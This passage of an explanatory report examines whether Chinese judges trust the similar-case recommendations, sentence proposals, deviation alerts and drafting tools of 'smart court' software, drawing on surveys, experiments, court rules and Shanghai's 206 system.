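# Chinese judges' trust and distrust in algorithmic recommendations

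## What the software tells judges and how trust can be measured

Courts across China give judges software that finds similar earlier cases, proposes prison terms, checks the evidence in a file, warns when a draft ruling looks unusual, and drafts parts of judgments. Chinese policy calls a court that runs its filing, trials and management on such systems a smart court. The 2017 national AI plan, quoted in The China Story's *Smart Courts*, gave a central place to a data platform that joins trials, personnel, public disclosure and monitoring. Whether judges believe what the software shows them is a separate question from whether it is accurate, because they may leave an accurate program unused or let a poor one influence their rulings.

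The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice, traces the use of advisory software in Chinese courts to 2006, when a district court in the city of Zibo introduced sentencing software it had developed with a technology company. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, which also issues rules for the lower courts, took up the idea nationally a decade later. Its 2022 guidance on AI set a deadline of the end of 2025 for every court to have such tools, and it barred AI from deciding any case in a judge's place. The software's output is therefore formally advice, but how easily a judge can reject it depends on the judge's position in the court.

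### A judge's position

Chinese courts at all levels accepted 37.486 million cases in 2025, 10.8 percent more than in 2024, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). Nearly three in ten of the cases they closed concerned enforcement rather than trial. China once had over 210,000 judges, but a reform left only about 120,000 of them in 2017, as Caixin reports in *Why Fewer Criminal Appeals Cases Are Getting Heard in China* (2023). If the number has stayed near that level, each judge averages a little over 300 cases a year. *Many Cases, Few Judges, and the Vanishing Three-Judge Trial* explains that this load, though light by the standards of some countries, was heavy in China because judges ran the whole process themselves, including writing and issuing summonses, until courts began turning assistant judges into clerks in 2015.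 In Shenzhen, where courts use a large language model (an AI system trained on text that can summarize files and write draft reasoning), the load reached 744 cases per judge in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (2026).

Courts also grade judges on measures such as the number of cases they close, the average length of their trials and the share of their rulings that the parties appeal. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, reports that many judges object to these measures. They argue that an appeal shows that a party is unhappy with a ruling, not that the ruling is wrong, and that judges with complicated cases look slow. Judges graded this way benefit from a tool that saves time or prevents an appeal, even if they think little of its output.

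Most cases are routine, and a single judge decides them. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, describes how courts handle the rest. A panel of judges hears them. Harder cases go on to a meeting of experienced colleagues, and the most difficult or sensitive may reach the adjudication committee, a body of senior judges inside each court that can decide the case itself. The court's president, vice-presidents and division heads supervise throughout. Before the reforms that began in 2014, a judgment had no force until one of these leaders signed it. The reforms removed this requirement and made judges accountable for life for the quality of the cases they decide, but leaders kept the power to intervene in certain cases, such as those that might cause unrest or contradict an earlier decision. They may ask for a report, read the file, sit in on the hearing or tell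 the judge to reconsider.

This kind of supervision is common. The SPC reported that leaders reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, a number equal to well over a third of the cases courts accepted. Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, describes the review as a notable concern of SPC president Zhang Jun, who distinguishes it from the old approval system.

On appeal, a higher court may uphold a ruling, change it, or send the case back for a new trial, and the judge's superiors will learn of the outcome. Papagianneas found that the high court in Jiangxi province built a platform where leaders can follow the cases that a higher court has changed or sent back.

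### Five kinds of output

Some systems automatically show judges earlier judgments, which is known as similar-case recommendation. The program at the high court of Inner Mongolia extracts the basic facts from a case and produces a report with similar cases, the relevant legal provisions and any other suits between the same parties. Other systems leave the search to the judge. A court in Xinjiang has a desktop site where judges set their own criteria, and a mobile app where they choose from tags generated from a document. Judges can read the results, quote them or ignore them, though Supreme People's Court (SPC) rules require them to search in certain cases (mandatory similar-case search). According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Answers Database*, guiding cases carry the most weight, followed by the reference cases in a national database that opened in early 2024, and then all other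 cases. The national database held a little over 5,300 cases by March 2026.

The software proposes a sentence as a number or a range. In the Oxford Institute's example of a drunk-driving case, the judge picks factors from a list, such as the blood alcohol level and the damage done, and the software displays the average sentence in past cases with the same factors. Anything missing from the list, such as a defendant's sick child, has no effect on this average. The judge may disregard the proposed sentence.

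Evidence checks cover the contents of the case file rather than the outcome of the case. The 206 system, which police, prosecutors and judges in Shanghai use for criminal cases, checks whether each required piece of evidence is in the file. This is probably the easiest output for a judge to verify, since the judge can open the file and look. A checklist cannot establish whether a witness told the truth.

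A deviation alert comes after the judge has drafted a ruling. The Jiangsu high court's platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence and computes a ratio from the gap between the prediction and the judge's own figure. If the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, a warning appears. If the ratio is simply the gap divided by the prediction, a draft of 42 months against a predicted 30 gives 40 percent, which would trigger an alert in a court with a threshold of, say, 25 percent. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, an essay drawing on fieldwork and documents, reports that judges must justify the deviation to court leadership before they go on, and that some platforms propose a correction. Other warnings are about the type of case. At Yibin, in Sichuan, each court chooses which types the system should flag to a higher court, where a person then decides what to do, according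 to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*.

Draft reasoning is text for the judgment itself. Hainan's high court has a system that extracts the key facts of a case and helps write the judgment using earlier rulings. Luo describes newer platforms, still experimental, that use preset templates to produce a whole opinion, from the facts to the verdict. Judges can in principle rewrite any of this text, but judges at one Jiangsu court called their platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views before the text became final.

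So although the SPC's guidance lets judges ignore any output, the consequences of doing so depend on the tool. Nothing may happen to a judge who ignores a list of old cases, but one who ignores an alert must at least defend that choice, in writing or in speech, to the people who appraise the judge's work.

### Similar judgments in similar cases

The official purpose of most of these tools is to achieve "similar judgments in similar cases". *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) explains that the SPC uses this slogan to mean that a judge should apply the same criteria as earlier judgments of the same court, the court above it, and other courts where the case offers guidance.

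In a common-law country, the doctrine of precedent does much to keep rulings consistent, because a lower court has to follow what a higher court decided on the same point. Chinese judges apply statutes and the SPC's interpretations of them, and ordinary earlier judgments are not binding in later cases. Two judges in neighbouring districts can therefore read the same article differently and both act within the law. The SPC can correct this by issuing guidance, but only slowly. In 2025 it issued 15 interpretations, 20 guiding cases and 641 "typical" cases, for a court system with more than 37 million cases. Software that shows every judge earlier rulings, or measures how far a decision departs from them, could make rulings more consistent in disputes that the SPC's guidance will never cover.

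A second motive, supervising judges, bears more directly on trust. Papagianneas found in court reports and Chinese scholarship that once judges could issue rulings without a superior's signature, court leaders worried that judges had too much power and that rulings were becoming inconsistent. Du also links the slogan to the supervision of trials. The SPC's 2026 report presents its new unified platform for all courts as a remedy for inconsistent rulings and as a way for managers to step in on early warnings instead of after the event. The software therefore both assists judges and helps managers oversee them, often in the same window.

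The slogan also leaves open who decides that two cases are similar. According to Luo, internal court authorities often decide this, not the law. In a separate essay, Papagianneas reports that Chinese scholars worry technology could gain more authority than judges, even though substantive justice depends on the circumstances of each case. A judge can argue that the reasons behind a precedent do not fit the present facts, but an average sentence comes with no reasons to dispute. It deserves trust only if the past sentences were sound and the program grouped the right cases together. Both are open to doubt, so a judge may be right to distrust such a tool. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) found in *Automating Fairness?* that the courts' data were incomplete and that the algorithms had often gone untested.

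### Trust, reliance and defensive use

Suppose a judge has read the file in a theft case and leans towards a sentence of 36 months, but the software recommends 30. The judge decides that 30 is probably better, because the program draws on thousands of theft cases, and imposes 30 months. This judge trusts the output, meaning the judge believes it is likely to be right or useful. The judge also relies on it, because it changed the sentence.

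A judge can rely on the program without trusting it. Suppose the judge thinks the recommendation leaves something out, perhaps that the victim was old and lost all her savings, but still writes the recommended 30 because 36 would mean a conversation with the division head.

Or suppose the judge had settled on 30 before seeing the software's proposal but cites it in the file in case the prosecutor appeals. This is defensive use. The proposal didn't affect the ruling, only how the judge protected it, and the judge needs no opinion about whether the software is any good to use it this way.

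The three situations look alike from the outside, because each ends in a 30-month sentence and a logged visit to the same page on the court's computer. They call for quite different responses, though. Better software might persuade the judge who doubts the number, but it would not help the judge who fears the division head.

Trust and reliance can also occur separately in less obvious ways. A judge may trust a proposal without relying on it, because it only confirms a figure the judge had already chosen. Another may dismiss the proposal but still move towards it without noticing, ending at 33 months. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls a later judgment towards it.

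A tool's accuracy should affect whether judges trust it, and some observers expect it to be decisive. Zhuhao Wang, a law professor in Beijing, said in an early-2020s interview on court technology that a tool with a persistently high error rate would only get in judges' way and that they might not like using it. He put human judges' own error rate at between 10 and 20 percent. His comments are informed expectations, not findings about judges. They also concern whether judges would like a tool, and judges under supervision may have to use one they dislike.

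### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind judges' decisions. Only a judge can explain that 30 months was a concession to the division head, and an interviewer can ask what would have happened otherwise. But interviews are hard to conduct on a large scale, and people tend to tidy up their motives afterwards. Luo's phrase about multiple-choice justice comes from one court in one province, and Luo doesn't give the number of judges. It is evidence that some judges feel constrained by a drafting platform, but not of how many do or whether they would feel the same about a search tool.

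Surveys reach more people and record the attitudes they state, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. A judge who believes a system's proposals will agree that it is "useful", but so may a judge who doubts them and likes having something to show an appeal court. A high score could therefore reflect trust, defensive use, or relief at saving time.

Usage records are good evidence of how often judges use a system, but they do not show whether judges believed the answers or changed a ruling because of them. The SPC reported 7.38 million logins by judges in 2025, up 15.4 percent from the year before, to its national question-and-answer platform, where judges ask one another legal questions. Where judges are required to search, a record of a search shows that they followed the rules. Court-level results are even harder to interpret. The SPC noted that eight regions that had tried its unified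 platform for more than six months had lower appeal rates than the country as a whole, but those regions may have already differed from the rest before the trial.

Experiments can show whether a recommendation influences judges. A researcher randomly assigns judges to two groups, gives both the same case file, tells one group that the software proposes 30 months and the other that it proposes 42, and compares the sentences. A clear difference between the groups means that the recommendation influenced the judges, whatever they say about it. The experiment does not explain why it influenced them. Judges sentencing an invented defendant also do not have to answer to a division head, so the result may miss the pressure that matters in a real court.

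Much of the literature rests on official documents. Papagianneas chose two model platforms from reports that court officials wrote for other officials, and he states that these reports show how the judiciary wants the technology to work, not how judges use it.

Outside researchers have limited access to Chinese judges. Judges who do talk have reason to be careful, because court leaders have wide discretion over their careers. According to studies that Papagianneas cites, this discretion is enough to dissuade judges from recording a leader's intervention in a case, even when the rules require it.

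## Similar-case search: irrelevant results and searches made to support a decision

Judges can safely ignore a list of recommended cases, so they have little reason to open one they think is useless. Their main recorded complaint is that the lists contain the wrong cases. But when the rules require a search, judges must produce results whatever they think of the tool, and other people read those results.

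### From an archive of judgments to a ranked list

Similar-case recommendation starts with an archive of old judgments. A program, sometimes with human help, labels each one with details such as the type of dispute, court, date, articles of law applied and outcome. It then extracts the same kind of details from the new case's complaint or indictment, such as who is suing whom and for how much, or what the defendant did and what injuries followed.

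Next, the program scores how closely each old judgment resembles the new case. One common method counts shared words. *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a research collection in which a formula called BM25 selects the 30 closest matches to a criminal case from more than 55,000 documents. In BM25, a word that appears in both texts raises the score, and rare words raise it more than common ones. In the classic version of the formula, a word found in half of all documents adds nothing, while a word found in one document in a hundred has a weight of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long documents from scoring higher merely because they contain more words.

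Newer methods turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close two lists are. They can match accounts that describe the same event in different words, but it is harder to see why a particular case came up. *类案检索技术研究综述* (2024), a survey of the technology, found that most Chinese search platforms were at an early stage and lacked stable, explainable algorithms.

Finally, the program sorts the judgments by score, perhaps moves recent rulings or those of higher courts up the list, and shows the judge the top few.

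### Why a correct match can be useless

Suppose a man borrows 400,000 yuan from a friend, signs a note and never repays. The friend sues the man and his wife. Nobody denies the loan, so the only real issue is whether the wife shares the debt. Under China's Civil Code she does if she signed for it or approved it later, or if the money met the family's everyday needs. A loan this large probably goes beyond everyday needs, in which case the friend must prove that the money went into the couple's shared life or business, or that both of them agreed to borrow it. The judge would like to know what other courts have accepted as proof, such as whether bank transfers to a shop are enough if the wife works there at weekends.

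The court registered the case as a loan dispute, and the software searches only by that category. It returns judgments about forged notes, excessive interest and guarantors who refused to pay. These all fit the category, but none helps with the question about the wife.

Adding a label for the spouse's liability may not fix this. Suppose the program compares four labels worth one point each: the type of dispute, the size of the loan, the existence of a written note, and a missed deadline. A judgment against an unmarried borrower might match on all four, while a judgment about a wife's liability for a smaller loan with no written note would match on two. If the spouse's liability becomes a fifth label, also worth one point, the useless judgment still ranks first, by four points to three. The new label has to be worth more than two points to reverse the order. But in the next case the wife may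 admit that she shares the debt while the husband says that his signature is forged, and the same weighting would push the wrong judgments to the top. The right weights depend on what the parties dispute, which a program can determine only from their arguments.

Counting words has a similar weakness. The word "wife" appears in judgments on whether a wife owed money, but also in many that mention her once while describing the borrower's household.

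Under the official definition, a similar case must resemble the pending one in its basic facts, its points of contention and the legal questions it raises, so a shared type of dispute is not enough. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* (2020), a commentary on rules that the SPC issued that July, quotes this definition and describes it as still vague enough to cause controversy in difficult cases. A judge may therefore reject a recommended case because the program matched on too little, or because two lawyers could reasonably disagree about what counts as similar.

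Sorting the useful cases from the useless ones takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software shows ten cases, two of them useful, and the judge needs three minutes to assess each one. The judge spends 30 minutes, or 15 minutes per useful case. For a judge with 300 cases a year, this comes to 150 hours, or almost 19 eight-hour days. At Shenzhen's 2025 load of 744 cases per judge, it would be 372 hours. Few judges would spend this time. A judge who finds nothing in the first two or three results will probably close the window, even if the eighth is on point. The judge can do this simply because the list is rarely worth the effort, without having any view about algorithms in general.

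### What judges have said about the results

In his 2019 essay *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"), Zuo Weimin, a law professor at Sichuan University, reports on his study of courts in a city he calls C, in a province he calls S. Some judges there described three faults in their court's similar-case system. It could not find precisely matching cases. Its cases came from too few places, mainly provinces such as Henan and Shandong. It also had plenty of judgments from some years and none from others. Many judges therefore left the court's internal network and searched on commercial platforms instead. Zuo adds that some judges in Jiangsu's basic-level courts, the lowest tier, said they had not used their province's "smart trial" system at all.

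Zuo does not give the number of judges for either place. He had already described the visit to city C in a 2018 article, so the complaints are at least eight years old and concern software that courts may since have replaced. But the complaints are specific, which makes them better evidence than a general remark that the software isn't very good. A judge who objects that the cases all come from Henan has at least looked at the results.

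Irrelevant results are partly due to the archive being searched. Zuo points out that developers relied heavily on China Judgments Online, the SPC's public website of rulings, which covers drunk driving far better than crimes by officials or suits against the government. He also argues that a published judgment contains only a small part of what led to the decision. The discussions of the panel and the adjudication committee stay in internal files, as does the judge's own report on the trial. Two judgments can therefore look alike even though they were decided for quite different reasons, and better matching would not reveal this. Zuo also criticizes the programs, which mostly used general-purpose technology with little adaptation to law.

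Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024) make similar points from inside the courts in *从经验理性到数字理性*, which examines "embedded" platforms that push similar cases to judges. All three work at the Hongkou District People's Court in Shanghai, Xiao in its Party leadership group, Ji in the commercial division and Niu in the civil division. They list four areas of difficulty: the underlying data and infrastructure, the processing of information, the governance of the algorithms, and how judges refer to and cite the cases they receive. Their remedies include a search model built on a map of each case's legal elements, which might treat the wife's liability as a separate element instead of including it under "loan dispute".

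The article matters because members of a court in one of China's most digitally ambitious judicial systems treated these problems as unsolved, in a journal from the SPC's own publishing house. It doesn't report how many Hongkou judges ignore the recommendations.

Sixth Tone's commentary cites a July 2020 report by a well-known legal blogger that at least 20 courts had cited an SPC opinion that did not exist. The commentary suggests that some of the judges, overworked or inexperienced, had used general search engines such as Baidu, which are convenient but often lead to unreliable sources. If so, they trusted a general search engine over the official tools because it was quicker.

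### Judges who search without being told

Chinese judges are trained to apply statutes, but Gu Peidong, another law professor at Sichuan University, argues that they also have a use for earlier cases. *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应* (2018) describes judges, prosecutors, lawyers and parties looking up earlier judgments even though no rule requires it. Gu calls this the spontaneous use of precedents, and considers it so widespread that he describes it as a quiet revolution.

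He starts his explanation with the number of cases available. At the start of 2018 the SPC had issued 92 guiding cases, which lower courts are supposed to follow, while China Judgments Online held more than 38 million documents. A judge with an unusual dispute had little chance of finding a similar one among the guiding cases but a fair chance of finding one in the larger collection. The statutes were also often too general, and new kinds of business produced disputes that the drafters had not foreseen. It is easier to borrow another court's approach than to work out from scratch how a broad article applies to messy facts.

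Gu distinguishes two uses of an earlier judgment. Judges use it to guide their own thinking, because it shows which facts mattered to another court and which arguments failed. They also use it to persuade other people. For example, a judge can show a party how a similar claim ended and suggest a settlement or a withdrawal. Judges rarely name the earlier case in the ruling, and may write instead that "judicial practice generally holds" a certain view, which makes one court's decision sound like the view of courts in general.

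The essay reports no interviews or survey, so it doesn't show what share of judges behave this way. *China's Evolving Case Law System In Practice* supports the general picture, describing ordinary earlier cases as a kind of soft precedent that Chinese legal professionals use often and in various ways, with the intellectual property courts in the lead.

Gu's account also fits Zuo's better than it first appears. The judges in city C who gave up on their court's system distrusted the court's selection of cases, but they still looked for earlier cases on a commercial website.

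An experiment with judges suggests the same. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave 48 Chinese judges an invented appeal based on a case from the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, using foreign material to control which law the judges knew. Each judge had up to an hour with the briefs, the statute and one randomly assigned precedent, which weakly opposed, weakly favoured or strongly favoured the defendant's position. Of the judges who received the strongly favourable precedent, 60 percent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent in the other two groups.

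The computer also logged what the judges read. They spent 13 percent of their time on the precedent and 4 percent on the statute, and 68 percent of them opened the precedent first. Only 29 percent mentioned the precedent in their written reasons. In earlier surveys, most Chinese judges had said that precedent played little or no part in their decisions.

So Chinese judges seem willing to read and be influenced by a relevant case they did not ask for, which is roughly what recommendation software promises to provide. The finding needs to be replicated, though. The groups were small, and the judges in the experiment had no supervisor or appeal court to think about. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, later ran a larger version with 299 judges from seven countries, including China, and found a barely detectable effect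 of precedent across the whole group.

### What a slanted list does to the person who reads it

Recommendation software may select cases that lean one way. Wang and colleagues tested how such a selection affects sentencing. Their participants were 94 criminal law students, not judges. All were at master's level or above, or about to begin a master's degree, and 82 had passed the national judicial exam. The researchers dropped five who finished in under half an hour, which they thought too fast for serious work. The average was about 75 minutes.

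Each participant sentenced the same four defendants, one each for injury, robbery, rape and murder. The crime was given, so participants decided only the length of the sentence. With each case, they saw a list of six earlier cases. To make these lists, the researchers took the 30 closest matches from their collection, sorted them by severity and divided them into light, middle and harsh sets of ten. A light list contained three light cases and three middle ones, a harsh list three middle and three harsh, and a mixed list two from each set. The researchers randomly assigned which kind of list each participant saw for each crime.

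| Crime | Average with light list (months) | Average with mixed list | Average with harsh list | Sentence in the real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 42 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 39 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 156 |

Harsh lists raised sentences for robbery, rape and murder, by conventional tests of significance. For robbery, participants with a harsh list gave sentences a year longer on average than those with a mixed list. Light lists did not significantly lower sentences for any of the four crimes. The researchers made twelve comparisons, and after a strict correction for that number, only the difference between the light and harsh lists for robbery would remain significant.

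In the injury case, ten participants chose supervision or short-term detention, the lightest penalties available. None of them had seen a light list, and six had seen a harsh one. In interviews, all ten said the earlier cases had influenced them. Some reasoned that their defendant had done something much less serious than the people on the list and deserved a lighter penalty. A harsh list can therefore lead to a lighter sentence if the reader treats it as a contrast instead of a model.

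The experiment's results may not apply to judges, because, as Wang and colleagues warn, most law students lack practical experience and training in sentencing. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of robbers probably has a firmer idea of the normal range and would be influenced less. Being influenced by a list also doesn't necessarily make a sentence less accurate. For rape and murder, participants given harsh lists came closer to the real sentence than those given mixed ones. Still, the study shows that changing the mix of cases can noticeably change the sentences given by people with legal training, even when every case on the list is a plausible match. Most participants said that the lists helped and that they were confident in their sentences, but their confidence did not prevent this influence.

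The same effect could reach people who never use the software, because a judge who prepares a list for colleagues chooses the mix of cases they see.

### The 2020 rules

The SPC first required search reports from its own judges. Under a rule in its 2017 measures on judicial responsibility, which Gu quotes, the judge handling a case at the SPC had to search for similar and related cases that the SPC had decided or was still hearing, and write up the results. Some provincial-level courts followed. According to Wang and Sun's Chinese commentary on the later national rules, Beijing's high court issued guidance touching on similar-case search in December 2019, and Jiangsu's introduced compulsory search reports on 14 July 2020.

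The Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued the national rules on 27 July 2020, and they took effect four days later, according to the Library of Congress's *Supreme People's Court Issues Guidance on Similar-Case Searches* (2020). The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* (2020) explains that the rules put into writing much of what courts were already doing and added some new duties. The SPC issued them for trial use as guidance, which is weaker than its formal interpretations of law.

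Under these rules, a judge must search in four situations. The first is when the case is due to go to a meeting of specialist judges or to the adjudication committee. China Justice Observer lists the others as when there are no clear or settled rules on the point, when the court president or a division head requests a search under their supervisory powers, and whenever else a search seems necessary. An ordinary loan case with a clear answer fits none of these, but the loan case with the wife might fit one if courts in the province disagree about what proves a shared business.

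The judge looks first for guiding cases, then for the SPC's typical cases and judgments, then for reference cases and judgments from the province's high court, and finally for judgments from the next court up and the judge's own court. Outside the guiding cases, rulings from the past three years take priority. A judge who finds a similar case at one level need not search the levels below. According to Sixth Tone's commentary, the ranking does not settle some conflicts clearly, such as whether a four-year-old high court ruling should prevail over a more recent one by an intermediate court, the tier below.

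After searching, the judge explains the results in the panel's deliberations, the discussion among specialist judges and the trial report, or writes a separate search report that goes into the case file. Under the rules, the account should be objective, complete and accurate. It should state who searched, when, on which platform and how, what the search found, the main holdings of the similar cases, the disputed points in the pending case, and whether the judge followed or drew on the earlier cases.

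The judge handling the case, not the software company or the court's technical office, is responsible for the search being genuine and accurate. At least on paper, that remains true when the platform misses the one decision that matters. A careful judge therefore has a reason to search a second platform, while one who is busy has a reason to write down only what is easy to defend.

Wang and Sun note in *Commentary on Supreme Court's Guiding Opinions on Similar Cases* that only the guiding cases in a report bind in practice. According to Reed Smith's *Discussion of the New SPC Guidance and its practical implications* (2020), when similar cases contradict one another, the court should weigh factors such as the level of the courts that decided them, their dates, and whether an adjudication committee had discussed them.

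### Whom the report has to satisfy

Court leaders are among the possible readers of a search report, since a court president or division head can demand the search. *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System?* (China Justice Observer, 2020) summarizes an article in which two Supreme People's Court (SPC) judges gave the supervision of judges as one purpose of the new search system. A contributor to the Supreme People's Court Monitor goes further and argues that the SPC's main motive was consistency within its own administration rather than respect for precedent.

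Unlike the judge, members of the adjudication committee did not hear the trial, so they depend on the judge's account of the case and of how courts elsewhere apply the law. If the effect Wang and colleagues found in students also holds for senior judges, a report with five cases supporting one side could shift the committee's view as well as inform it.

Parties also cite cases. According to Reed Smith, when a party or prosecutor relies on a guiding case, the court must state whether it follows that case and why. The court has more freedom in how it responds to other cases. If a lawyer submits four favourable judgments, the judge may still want to see four that favour the other side.

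The appeal court can reverse the ruling, and its past decisions are the best evidence of what it will accept. Sixth Tone's commentary predicts that the lowest courts will be tempted to follow the intermediate court above them, even where a higher court has argued the point better, because most of their appeals end there. A judge may cite the intermediate court because they believe it is right or only because it will hear the appeal, and the search report would look the same in either case.

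Digital files make all of this easier for superiors to inspect. Fan Chuanming, a law professor in Shanghai, argues in *被敞视的法官* (roughly "The Judge in Full View") that court systems have turned supervision from a check before or after the ruling into continuous observation, in which each step leaves a trace. He expects pressure towards uniformity of form, including standardized procedures and appraisals. A search report suits this kind of supervision because an inspector can see at once whether it exists, but needs much longer to judge the quality of the search.

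### Deciding first and searching afterwards

In the example of the couple and the loan, the judge is convinced after the hearing that the money went into the shop and that the wife owes it too. The case is going to the adjudication committee, so the rules require a search. The judge types in "shared business" and "joint debt", opens a dozen results, keeps five in which the wife had to pay and closes the rest. All five cases are real, and the search report describes them correctly. The committee sees five courts in agreement and approves the ruling.

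Searching for cases to support a decision is a defensive use of the platform. Even a poor platform may work quite well for this, because the judge needs only a few cases that agree with the decision rather than a fair sample of all cases.

The evidence on how often judges search for cases to support a decision they have already made is indirect. Judges can find rulings on either side, since Gu says that contradictory judgments on the same question are common, even among the SPC's own. He also describes a motive, which is that judges use precedents as arguments aimed at other people. The rules make the practice easy because the duty to search often arises when a case is about to go to a meeting, and by then the judge has usually heard the evidence and formed a view. All of this makes the practice likely, but none of these sources counts the reports written this way or quotes a judge who admits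 to writing one. Judges would find that hard to admit because the rules require an objective and complete account.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a randomly assigned precedent changed judges' decisions, which is some evidence that judges don't use precedents only to justify decisions they have already made. But each judge received one precedent and had no others to choose from. A judge who can search thousands of judgments has far more freedom to find one that agrees with them. The written reasons in the experiment also revealed little about the precedent's influence, since most of the judges never mentioned it. Presumably, written reasons can also cite a case that had no influence.

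These searches may also have an innocent explanation. Judges everywhere form a provisional view and then test it. A judge who thinks the wife is liable may search for similar rulings for reassurance, but also to find rulings that point the other way, such as a high court decision that transfers to a shop prove nothing by themselves. Searching with a hypothesis in mind is also more efficient than reading at random, particularly when most results are irrelevant. If the judge finds no contrary rulings, an honest report will contain only cases that agree with the provisional view.

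Scholars describe a legal method in which the search comes first. In *类案适用的司法论证*, Yang Zhiwen (2022) sets out a sequence in which the judge finds candidate cases, argues that they are similar to the present case, and then reasons from them to a result. The last stage includes answering objections, such as by showing why a difference between the two cases does not matter. Yang also observes that judges lack a settled method and work in different ways. A judge who works in another order may never have learned this one. Whether a contrary case could still have changed the judge's mind matters more than the order.

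Researchers could test whether judges use searches to support decisions they have already made. Court systems already record when a judge searches and when a judge saves a draft. If drafts rarely change after a search, even when the results include strong contrary rulings, the search probably has little effect on the decision. A draft finished before the search doesn't by itself show that the judge had settled on a decision, because the judge may still have been willing to discard it.

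A second check is to repeat the search. Suppose an independent clerk uses the same platform and finds 20 rulings on whether a spouse shares a business debt, 12 that hold the spouse liable and 8 that do not. A judge who picked five of these at random would get five that favour liability only about 5 percent of the time. A single one-sided report would mean little, and the judge might have good reasons for the choice, such as a preference for higher courts. But if a large share of a court's reports were one-sided on questions where rulings of equal rank were divided, chance could not explain it. The 2020 rules already require judges to record the platform and the method, so in principle someone could repeat the search, but the rules do not require anyone to do so.

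An experiment would most clearly show whether judges search for similar cases to test a ruling or to support one they have already settled on. Judges would write down a provisional ruling, then be randomly given a list of cases that mostly support it or mostly oppose it. Judges who were testing their view would change it more often after seeing the opposing list, while those looking for support would keep the ruling and continue searching until they found a case that backed it. Having a supervisor read the search report in half of the trials would show how much this behaviour depends on being reviewed.

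### Search tools since 2024

The most important change since these complaints is the SPC's national case database of 2024. It contains cases that courts have selected and reviewed, each with a summary of the point decided, whereas the older systems drew on whatever the courts had put online. The summaries address part of what the judges in city C disliked, because a reader can quickly tell from one such as "when a spouse shares a business debt" whether the case is relevant. In its operating rules of May 2024, the SPC also told courts to search the database when they try cases, which extends the duty far beyond the four situations of 2020.

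The new database's drawback is its limited coverage. China Judgments Online already had 98.9 million documents in August 2020, according to Sixth Tone, or more than 18,000 for every case in the new database. Judges may now find good answers to common problems quickly, but when a problem is unusual they are likely to find nothing and return to the larger, messier collections. As the duty to search has grown, judges have had to make more searches in cases where they expect to learn nothing.

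Scholars writing as the database arrived still considered the problem unsolved. Xiao, Ji and Niu wanted to use it as the foundation for better recommendations, which implies that the platforms they examined still needed one. In *司法类案运用的困境及突破*, Sun (2024) writes that the use of similar cases has had some success in making rulings more consistent but still faces many obstacles, and insists that judges must establish that a case is really similar before relying on it. Researchers also have trouble defining the task of case retrieval. *Further Exploration of Legal Case Retrieval*, a more recent survey by Yang, Zhang and Yao, criticizes earlier surveys for leaving the definition unclear and not keeping up with new methods.

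Large language models could fix the failure in the loan example. A model that reads the pleadings can identify that the parties are arguing about the wife and search for that, even if nobody has created a label for it in advance. New interviews are needed to learn whether judges' current tools do this reliably and whether judges have noticed, because Zuo's judges were talking about software from 2018 or earlier, and the Hongkou article appeared in the same year as the new database. Better matching would address only the complaint about relevance. It would also help judges who have already decided a case to find rulings that support their decision more quickly.

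## Shanghai's 206 system: opaque sentence proposals and the pull of a number

A program calculates the proposed sentence, in months, from the case file and many past judgments. Unlike a recommended case, the proposal contains no reasoning, so a judge cannot tell from it why the sentence is 30 months rather than 36.

Shanghai's 206 system is the best-known Chinese program of this kind. The city's high court developed it with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, more than 400 officials from the courts, police and prosecutors' office advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to code into the system. By September 2025 the system was in its fourth version, and courts in Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and several other places had similar systems from iFlytek.

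Sentencing was only part of the original plan. Official reports at the launch presented the system as a remedy for wrongly decided cases, which they blamed on weak or illegal evidence, poor checking of evidence and differences between the officials who handle cases. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer said that the software made it impossible to fabricate evidence, but no checklist can do that. Shuai Yinan (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, a study of what such software can and cannot do, reports that the system had evidence standards for 71 common offences. At a robbery and murder trial in January 2019, the system transcribed the hearing and displayed items of evidence on a screen when the judge or the lawyers asked for them.

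### From a case file to a number of months

The system first looks for similar cases by matching labelled facts. Shuai explains that a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, takes these facts from documents such as the arrest approval and the record of a search.

A separate model proposes the sentence. For theft, it was trained on 300,000 cases from across the country. Its inputs include the criminal act, the offender's state of mind, his conduct before and after the crime, and circumstances that commonly affect sentencing for any offence. The training data also include the statutory penalty range, the benchmark sentence from which the court starts, and the final sentence. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, the legal scholars Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin put the number of variables at more than 50, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven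 him. They studied the system using data from Shanghai's procuratorate and their own fieldwork, and summarized their results after a workshop in July 2025.

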